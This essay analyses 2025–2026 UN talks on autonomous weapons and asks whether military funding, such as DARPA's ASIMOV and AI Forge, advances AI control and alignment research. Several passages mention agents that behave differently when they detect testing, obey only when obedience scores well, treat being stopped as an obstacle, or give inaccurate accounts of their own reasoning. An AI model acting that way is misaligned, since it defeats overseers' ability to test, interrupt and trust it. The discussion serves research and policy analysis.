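The draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. This adds the ICRC's point about prediction to Article 51(4)(c), which bans attacks whose effects cannot be limited. If the draft became binding law, it would largely settle whether using an unpredictable weapon is illegal. For now, that depends on how lawyers interpret the older rule. But the draft covers only particular uses, so a navy could keep a drone for use over the open sea even if it may not fly it over a city.

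The draft then lists measures that states "should" take. Several could become technical requirements:

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What engineers could build | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict target types, duration, area and number of attacks | A target list, a timer, a geofence and a counter | How long, how far and how many |
| Make timely deactivation possible "and/or" include self-destruction or a similar mechanism | A radio command, or a device that works without one | How quickly, and how often it may fail |
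| Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention | Settings that only a person can change | What counts as significant |
| Test the system, including in realistic simulations | A simulator and a set of trials | Which conditions, how many trials and what error rate |

The third measure expressly includes changes made through "real-time machine learning", but it would not necessarily stop a drone from learning in flight. The drone could keep the same area and the same instruction to attack troop carriers while what it classified as a troop carrier gradually shifted. Unless a reviewer treated that shift as a change in the mission, the rule would not cover the most worrying kind of self-learning.

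The draft repeats the wording of Article 36 on legal reviews. It adds that states should review any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Under that wording, a state should review an autonomous weapon again if a vendor's new model made it much worse at recognising civilian vehicles at night.

By July 2026 the draft had become stricter. According to the ICRC, it required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and also called for traceability and explainability. Article 51(4) does not require a weapon to be explainable, so explainability would have been a new demand on designers.

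In the last week of talks, the group cut the text back. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, gives some of the reasons. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had removed a paragraph against states making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations objected that its "shall" implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. He kept another paragraph, apparently the one on predictability, although some delegations did not regard its terms as agreed humanitarian law.

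The group adopted the final version by consensus on 4 September. The following week, according to the United Nations transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed subjects missing from it: legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, the technical characteristics of tests, and how to put accountability into practice. The first two matter most for AI because they concern weapons that change after a reviewer has approved them.

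The American delegate said the group needed more time to agree on when and how to review modifications. But the United States already requires new tests when a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Its caution in Geneva is therefore weak evidence that it opposes such checks, and it may instead want to decide for itself when they apply.

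The final text's definition of an autonomous weapon may be wider than the one in earlier drafts. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, compares the versions. Earlier drafts covered a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technological components. The adopted text covers weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without operator intervention.

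Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not functionally integrated with it. The chair told delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, any of several sensors or programs might supply the target for a given strike, and under the new wording each could count as part of the weapon. Each might then need an Article 36 review, though Sari is unsure whether governments intended that.

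On this reading, a headquarters agent that ranks targets would be part of an autonomous weapon if and only if the network could attack those targets without an officer's approval. A force could therefore avoid the definition by building in an approval step, which would itself be a form of control if the officer had time to check the evidence.

### The November 2026 conference

Most states wanted to turn these elements into an agreement. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee to urge the CCW to start negotiating an instrument. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports nine abstentions and five votes against, from the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Neither China nor any of the five countries that wrote the 2022 paper with the United States voted against the resolution.

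The resolution did not settle whether the instrument should be binding. At the CCW's review conference in November, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist, a legal news site, describes the 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. In August, the coalition had counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). That was a narrower question, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how many governments changed their minds.

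Before the conference, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 to draft a protocol that would bind the states that joined it. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the protocol drafted within a year. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia repeated that existing law was enough and raised procedural objections.

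The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. According to Jurist, the expert group received a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

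The Swiss assessment is partly fair, because the group now has to draft an instrument and not just discuss its elements. But the United States and Russia can still block a binding protocol in 2028, and a protocol adopted without them would not bind either country.

### When a rival reviews less strictly

Suppose two rival states each receive new targeting software every four months. One uses each version at once, and the other takes three months to review it. The second state is then behind for three months out of every four, but never by more than one version. If its reviews take six months and its staff can handle only one at a time, it has to skip versions, and its software will be between four months and a year behind. Part of the disadvantage therefore comes from a shortage of reviewers and testers, which a government can fix by hiring more.

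Verification is harder. An inspector can count the bomblets in an artillery shell, but a legal review is a file in a defence ministry, and a state can produce an impressive file without testing much. Even an inspector who examined a drone couldn't be sure of its limits, because its owner could later load different software or reset its timer from ten minutes to an hour. The December draft only encourages states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. In September, the United States and India supported exchanges of this general kind. Such exchanges could show that a rival has a review procedure, but not that its reviewers ever reject a weapon.

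Each side may therefore suspect the other of cutting corners and do the same. This argument is strongest in wartime, when soldiers can die because of a few months' delay and the people asking for tests are far from the front.

One reply is that an unreliable weapon endangers its own side, as the Patriot missile system did when it shot down American and British aircraft. A drone that attacks decoys also wastes its warhead. Tests that catch these faults are therefore worth paying for even if a rival skips them.

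But this reply does not cover every fault. When a drone strikes a civilian lorry deep in enemy territory, its owner loses a drone and perhaps some diplomatic support, while the victims suffer most of the harm. Software that distinguishes its owner's tanks from the enemy's may still be poor at recognising a school bus. Competition pushes states hardest to cut back the tests that protect civilians, which are the tests the law adds to those a commander would want anyway.

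Allies can provide some of the missing pressure. The five countries that joined the United States in the 2022 paper must do their own reviews of the American weapons they buy, so a manufacturer that wants their orders needs evidence their reviewers will accept. Allied commanders also want to know what a partner's machines will do near their own troops. But when only one ally makes a weapon that the others urgently need, the buyers may be pressed to accept weaker evidence. Allied pressure also has little effect on Russia or China, which do not depend on these buyers.

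Buyers would be in a stronger position if they asked for the same tests. Suppose a proper set of trials costs $3 million and five countries each order 4,000 drones of one model. If all five accept one set of trials, testing adds $150 to the price of each drone. If each insists on its own, testing adds $750, and a manufacturer that offers less testing looks much cheaper. But few states are known to review weapons, so many buyers may have nobody to read the results.

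Competition is therefore unlikely to end the demand for control, but it could narrow that demand to the properties armies want for their own purposes. Protection for civilians would then depend more on allies and buyers who insist on it, or on a treaty precise enough for outsiders to notice a breach.

### From a duty to a specification

The experts' draft gives engineers less specific requirements than the mine rules did. The December version calls for "timely" deactivation and a "defined perimeter" but gives no figures for either. The July draft says weapons must be "adequately predictable", a requirement the ICRC endorsed in August, but each state would still decide how many errors to accept.

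The need for consensus encourages qualitative wording, because governments that cannot agree on a number can often agree on a less precise term. The same convention did produce numerical requirements in its mine protocol, but some manufacturers could already meet those, whereas there is no accepted error rate for software that chooses targets.

The next two years of talks could still make parts of the draft more exact. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argues that the September text understates the progress but is a sufficient basis for negotiations. At the preparatory meeting, the United States suggested subgroups for particular legal or technical questions and said the work would need more sessions each year. These proposals could be a way to delay an agreement, but diplomats would also need such subgroups to write a technical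 annex. The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 without settling when a modified weapon needs another review.

For engineers, a limit's precision matters more than its legal force. A defence ministry could copy a voluntary limit on search time into a contract, while a binding duty to keep weapons "adequately predictable" would leave the manufacturer unsure what to build. Legal force matters later, when a state finds the limit inconvenient. The Pentagon dropped its own deadline for safer cluster munitions with a single memo, but Lithuania had to withdraw publicly from a treaty to regain the right to use them.

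States could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A majority could then write strict figures without American or Russian consent, but only the states that joined would have to follow them. Manufacturers elsewhere might still build to the figures to win orders from those states. South Africa and India warned in September against splitting the talks between forums.

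In any forum, the numerical limits states are most likely to agree on are how long a weapon may search, how far it may travel and how soon it must shut down after losing contact with its operator. Engineers can already measure all three. The ICRC's proposal to restrict targets to tanks, warships and similar objects would be nearly as easy to write into a contract, if states accepted it. Each country's own reviewers would probably still decide how often a weapon may mistake a civilian lorry for a military one.

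## Whether military spending on control helps alignment research

A defence ministry can buy timers, geofences and radio links because engineers can already build them. It needs research when it wants something no supplier can yet provide, such as good evidence of how an agent will behave in untested situations.

A legal duty could create that need in several ways. If a reviewer asks for evidence that testers don't know how to produce, the ministry has a reason to fund better test methods. A supplier has the same reason if its contract requires it to demonstrate some property. A research agency may pay for work years before there is a weapon to review. If a government publishes a standard, laboratories can work towards it without a contract. Test requirements and contract terms are often not public, but research agencies advertise for proposals, so their programmes leave a better record of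 why governments pay for control.

Much of that record comes from DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds speculative research. DARPA's work is an awkward test of the legal argument because no treaty requires the United States to review its weapons. But the ban on indiscriminate weapons does bind the United States, and the Pentagon has its own review policy, so the law could still have influenced what DARPA funds.

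### What DARPA has paid for

High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) is the clearest technical success. Its goal was to make drones and other vehicles hard to hack by using formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification under stated assumptions. Security Affairs, a cybersecurity news site, described it as a four-year effort with an estimated cost of $60 million.

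When the programme began, a team acting as hackers could take over the vehicles remotely. At the end, the team tried again on a helicopter called Little Bird while two test pilots were flying it, and failed, according to DARPA (2025). Kathleen Fisher, who managed the programme, explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the researchers rebuilt only the security-critical code, used a verified core program called seL4, and isolated the rest of the software. They also proved that a vehicle would act on any authenticated message it received. This is part of controllability, because a genuine order to turn back would take effect if it arrived, but jamming could still stop it from arriving.

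Armed forces would want to stop an enemy from flying their helicopters even without legal advice. The work on seL4 was also useful outside the armed forces. CSIRO's *Starting 2017 off strong*, by the Australian researchers behind seL4, describes the aim as better security for critical systems, "whether military or civilian".

Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) gave lawyers and ethicists a larger role. Its drones were meant to help soldiers in cities tell threats from civilians. A drone would approach an unknown person, give a warning or an instruction such as "turn north", and relay the person's response to a human, who would judge the risk. Defense One's *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019) reports that the programme's manager, Philip Root, met the ethicists before any engineers were under contract, and that he called this early analysis "absolutely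 essential".

The article identifies no design feature that the advisers changed, but the programme's manager clearly had the problem in mind. He told Federal Computer Week (2019) that a drone buzzing in someone's face will make them angry, and that the machines "shouldn't terrorize people who are not suspicious". URSA also served a military purpose, because soldiers are safer if they learn who is approaching before they meet them. Military police leaders watched a demonstration in April 2023 and considered how they might use the technology, according to Bennett, one of their officers.

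DARPA's ASIMOV program comes closer to what a reviewer needs. In its solicitation, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asks for benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a situation is for an autonomous weapon and how ready a weapon is to handle it. DARPA lists humanitarian law and Directive 3000.09 among the constraints. Developers would have to provide "test ports", through which testers could see a weapon's intermediate steps as well as its final choice.

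After a year, an ASIMOV benchmark should be able to evaluate 80% of scenarios and return the correct score in 68% of trials. After two years, both figures should reach 95%, but one score in 20 could still be wrong. A reviewer could use such scores to decide what needs more testing, but could hardly approve a weapon based on them.

DARPA (2024) announced seven ASIMOV contracts that December. *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that the company CoVar's contract was worth $8 million. *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (ASU News, 2025) reports that another went to academics at Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales. Australia has a treaty duty to review weapons, but the money came from the United States, which has no such treaty duty.

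DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) deals with enemy attempts to fool or manipulate military AI. Researchers have mostly demonstrated such attacks in laboratories, where they have full access to the system, so nobody knows how well the attacks would work in the field. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, gave this reason for finding out: "Our warfighters deserve to know the AI they're using is secure" (quoted by DARPA). Two other DARPA programmes have also worked on assurance. Assured Autonomy has looked for ways to keep safety evidence up to date for systems that learn, and AI Quantified has looked for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do.

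Britain has put more visible effort into rules and services than into research of this kind. Its defence ministry has a detailed directive on dependable AI and a platform where suppliers can test their models. Both create work for testing companies, but neither commits the ministry to paying for new research.

### The research clause and AI Forge

In June 2026, the president directed American agencies, in memorandum NSPM-11, to prioritize research on reliable, robust, steerable and controllable AI. The White House specified no funding for the order and made the whole memorandum subject to the availability of appropriations. By early December there was no public sign of a grant under it.

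The White House (2025) had already included "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" in its federal research priorities the previous September. Kratsios and Vought (2026) set out the next priorities in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, about six weeks after NSPM-11. They make AI for scientific discovery a central priority and tell agencies to favour AI work that industry is unlikely to do on its own. An agency could use that instruction to justify research on control.

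AI Forge is a joint programme of DARPA and the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of American university science. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that AI companies neglect some problems that matter to national security because solving them brings no immediate profit. It lists 15 research challenges, five each in interpretability (understanding why a model does what it does), control, and robustness against attack. Eight frontier AI companies helped choose the challenges at a workshop in January 2026.

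Any alignment researcher would recognise several of the challenges. One is to address goal misgeneralisation, in which a skill that worked in training fails badly in a new situation. Another is to contain agents whose learned goals may differ from what their operators want. A third is to find tests that predict real behaviour even when an agent can tell it is being tested. If this work succeeded, a reviewer would have a better chance of telling an agent that obeys orders from one that obeys only when obedience scores well.

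AI Forge derives from the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. It cannot be a result of NSPM-11, because DARPA launched it on 1 June, four days before President Trump signed the memorandum. It has produced nothing yet that a reviewer could use. In late August the programme's online forum, described in GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. The first funding round has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*.

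### Small for the Pentagon, large for alignment

Granted AI, a website that lists research grants, gives the size of an AI Forge project as roughly $750,000 to $3 million for one year. The sums for control research look tiny beside those for autonomy:

| What the money is for | Sum |
|---|---|
| HACMS, over four years | About $60 million, estimated |
| One of seven ASIMOV contracts | $8 million |
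| One AI Forge project, for a year | About $750,000 to $3 million |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million |
| The same group, fiscal 2027 | Up to $54.6 billion, requested |
| All drones and counter-drone technology, fiscal 2027 | $75 billion, requested |

The figures for the warfare group come from DefenseScoop (2026). The $75 billion figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) and includes the group's $54.6 billion. The group took over the work of Replicator, a programme launched in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap drones, which was struggling by 2025, according to Defense One (2026). If Congress grants the request in full, the group's budget will grow about 240-fold in a year.

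If AI Forge funded one project for each of its 15 challenges, it would spend between $11 million and $45 million. Even the larger sum is less than a thousandth of what the Pentagon wants for the group. The comparison is a little unfair, since buying machines always costs more than researching them, and the group also tests the systems it buys. But it suggests how much attention a programme manager is likely to give each.

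AI Forge could become one of the larger outside funders of academic alignment research while remaining a very small part of the defence budget. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners started a fund for alignment research in July 2025 with £15 million. Open Philanthropy, a large American charitable funder, planned to spend about $40 million that year on a call for technical AI safety research. AI companies also pay for research on their own models, and some of them probably spend more than either of these funders.

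Contract terms could matter more than any of these programmes. If the Pentagon required suppliers to spend 1% of that $54.6 billion on showing that their systems stay under control, this would fund $546 million of work in one year, about nine times the estimated cost of HACMS. Much of that work would be routine testing, but a supplier that could not pass a required test with existing methods would have to hire people to invent better ones. This is how a legal requirement would lead to research on a large scale.

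### What the law adds to self-interest

A commander who cared only about winning and keeping soldiers alive would still have paid for HACMS and SABER, which protect a force from having its machines hijacked or fooled. AI Forge also fits such a commander's interests. The document presenting its 15 challenges explains at length why the armed forces need understandable and controllable AI, but never mentions weapons reviews or the law of war. It does mention officials who certify systems for use, and some of AI Forge's results might well reach weapons reviewers. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) has the same emphasis. It makes AI and autonomy one of three priorities for dominance on the battlefield and describes the aim as "competitive advantage".

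URSA is a mixed case, because it would spare both soldiers and civilians. Our commander would have had the least reason to pay for ASIMOV, because a benchmark for how a weapon behaves near civilians mainly benefits people who will never use the weapon. DARPA ties ASIMOV to humanitarian law. The Naval Postgraduate School has a smaller project of this kind, in which unmanned systems search for a sailor overboard or escort a refugee lifeboat. All of the project's missions must comply with the law of armed conflict, even when the machines are far away for a long time.

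So the law is among the reasons for some American research, but as rules that a weapon must follow, and there is little sign that legal reviewers asked for the work. According to ASIMOV's solicitation, the program's benchmarks are for the Pentagon's testers. Legal reviewers may have complained privately for years that they lacked such a tool, but DARPA gave no hint of it, and the Pentagon's published ethical principles for AI are enough to explain the program.

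The law may change what researchers study more than how much research they do. Someone has to insist that tests include school buses as well as tanks, and humanitarian law gives that person an argument that does not depend on the commander's goodwill. Such tests would also help alignment researchers, who mostly want to know how a system treats interests that its user did not think to mention.

### Which research a reviewer could use

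Legal reviewers of weapons and alignment researchers often want answers to the same questions, for different reasons. The table below matches seven strands of research to a reviewer's needs.

| Strand | What a reviewer could learn | Does it transfer to general AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness testing | How much worse the system gets in bad weather or under attack | The methods do; the results for one system don't |
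| Uncertainty estimates | When the system should stop and ask | Yes, if they hold in unfamiliar situations |
| Interpretability | What caused an error, and where it may recur | Largely |
| Formal verification | Whether ordinary code enforces a limit | For the barriers around an agent, rarely for its judgement |
| Interruption | Whether an authorised person can stop the system in time | Yes |
| Honesty | Whether the system's account of its own actions is true | Yes |
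| Behaviour outside training | Whether an approval for one town makes sense in the next | Yes; this is a central problem of alignment |

The lines of research with the best results so far are mostly those that apply least to alignment. HACMS worked because engineers could write down exactly what the software had to do, such as ignore any message without a valid signature. Nobody can write such a specification for recognizing a civilian. But verification can still secure the software that confines an agent, which matters if the agent is good at finding gaps.

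Verification has been slow and expensive, and verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years. If AI tools that write proofs make the work much cheaper, armed forces may be able to get from civilian laboratories what DARPA once had to pay for. A legal demand for verified software would then influence purchases more than research. People would still have to check that a specification describes the right behavior.

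Uncertainty estimates are useful to a reviewer because they can become a condition of approval. Suppose an agent labels 1,000 vehicles and gets ten wrong. If it passes the 100 labels it is least sure about to an officer, and those include eight of the errors, only two errors remain among the other 900. The error rate for unchecked labels falls from 1% to about 0.2%. But in conditions it wasn't trained on, such as snow, the agent may be just as confident and far less accurate. AI Forge therefore asks for models that recognise the limits of their own competence and seek guidance when the stakes are high, an ability that would be equally useful in hospitals.

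SABER will contribute less here because it excludes language models. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that the programme deals with discriminative AI, which is software that sorts its inputs into categories, such as lorries and tanks. DARPA told a prospective bidder that experience of attacking language models might be somewhat relevant, but that the models themselves are out of scope.

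It is easy to build a switch that cuts power or revokes an agent's access to its tools, but harder to build an agent that carries on sensibly after an interruption, or that does not treat being stopped as an obstacle to its task. AI Forge covers both to some extent, with research on mechanisms that detect when an agent is going off course, correct it within moments, and either return it to its task or pause it safely.

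Honesty gets less direct attention, but reviewers would depend on it. After a mistaken strike, investigators would want to know why an agent recommended the target. Logs kept outside the agent can show which files it opened, but investigators could learn its reasons only from the agent or an interpretability tool. DARPA warns that automated explanations may be fluent without accurately describing what the model did.

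In one area, military demand makes legal review harder. AI Forge includes a challenge on securing systems that learn continuously in the field, which are the hardest kind to review, and it "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". Research that made continual learning safe would be valuable, but it is necessary only because commanders want machines that adapt faster than anyone can test them.

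### Objections to relying on military money

A ministry can satisfy legal review without any progress on alignment, for instance by restricting a simple drone to the open sea. The usual reply is that armed forces increasingly want general-purpose agents, for which geographic limits and frozen software are less adequate, and AI Forge suggests that some officials understand this. This is a good reply, but it means the pressure for alignment research comes from military ambition rather than the law, since a ministry could also satisfy the law by giving up on the agents.

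Secrecy is less of a problem during research than after a system enters service. ASIMOV's proposals were to be unclassified, though participants also had to handle some restricted information. AI Forge expects its researchers to share their results with other members of the forum, preferably under open-source licences, according to EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*. After HACMS ended, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to break into one of its quadcopters, and none succeeded (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*). But no force will publish ways to fool a drone it has in service. Alignment researchers would learn most from the failures of deployed agents under real pressure, which militaries have the strongest reason to hide.

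Obedience to a commander also does not guarantee good conduct. DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent "a key facet" of ASIMOV, and AI Forge defines control in terms of systems that reliably carry out human intent. An agent that met both standards perfectly would have carried out Martić's order to attack Zagreb. ASIMOV goes somewhat further, because its harder scenarios may include orders that raise dilemmas under humanitarian law. Research on obedience is still useful because, as many alignment researchers would point out, an agent that cannot reliably follow instructions cannot reliably follow good ones. But a funder that needs only obedience may stop paying for the research once agents obey reliably.

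The philosopher Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests a way to hold commanders responsible for what they ask of autonomous systems. Commanders would set out in advance what a system may do, much as patients write directives about their future medical care. They would first work through the system's decisions in simulation, slowed down for systems that act faster than people can think and sped up for those that spend weeks at sea. After the system had been used, investigators could compare what it did with what the commander had authorised. This would help expose a reckless commander, though it would not stop anyone from writing a criminal directive. It would also require systems that keep within their written limits, which is a useful problem for alignment researchers to work on.

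Better control may also put more weapons into use, as DARPA openly acknowledges. ASIMOV's solicitation compares its benchmarks to the standards that preceded the spread of Bluetooth and mobile phones, and AI Forge is meant to speed up adoption by industry and government. Suppose a targeting system wrongly selects one civilian vehicle in every 100 strikes, and a force uses it for 1,000 strikes a year, hitting ten civilian vehicles. If research cuts the rate to one in 500, the force would still hit ten if it carried out 5,000 strikes a year. At 20,000 strikes it would hit 40, four times the original number.

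Defenders of the research can answer that rivals will push armed forces to field these systems anyway, so the choice is between good and bad versions. That will be right in some wars, but it is less convincing where a failed legal review would have kept a weapon out of cities altogether, because the research helps the weapon pass. Alignment research has the same problem in civilian life, where more dependable agents are given more responsibility, although civilian agents are not usually meant to kill people.

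Finally, the people best able to do the work may refuse it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested the company's part in Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. The Pentagon has since become a more demanding customer. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes NSPM-11 as urging closer collaboration with AI companies as long as they comply with the Pentagon's demands. Anthropic, which does a lot of alignment research, did not comply and has lost much of its military business.

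Universities seem keener. DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to the programme's first call, which was open only to American institutions and limited to one response each. An administrator's signature on a response does not commit any professor to the work. But a joint programme with a civilian science agency is easier to join than a weapons project, and researchers who still refuse will be able to use the results if the forum keeps to its preference for open licences.
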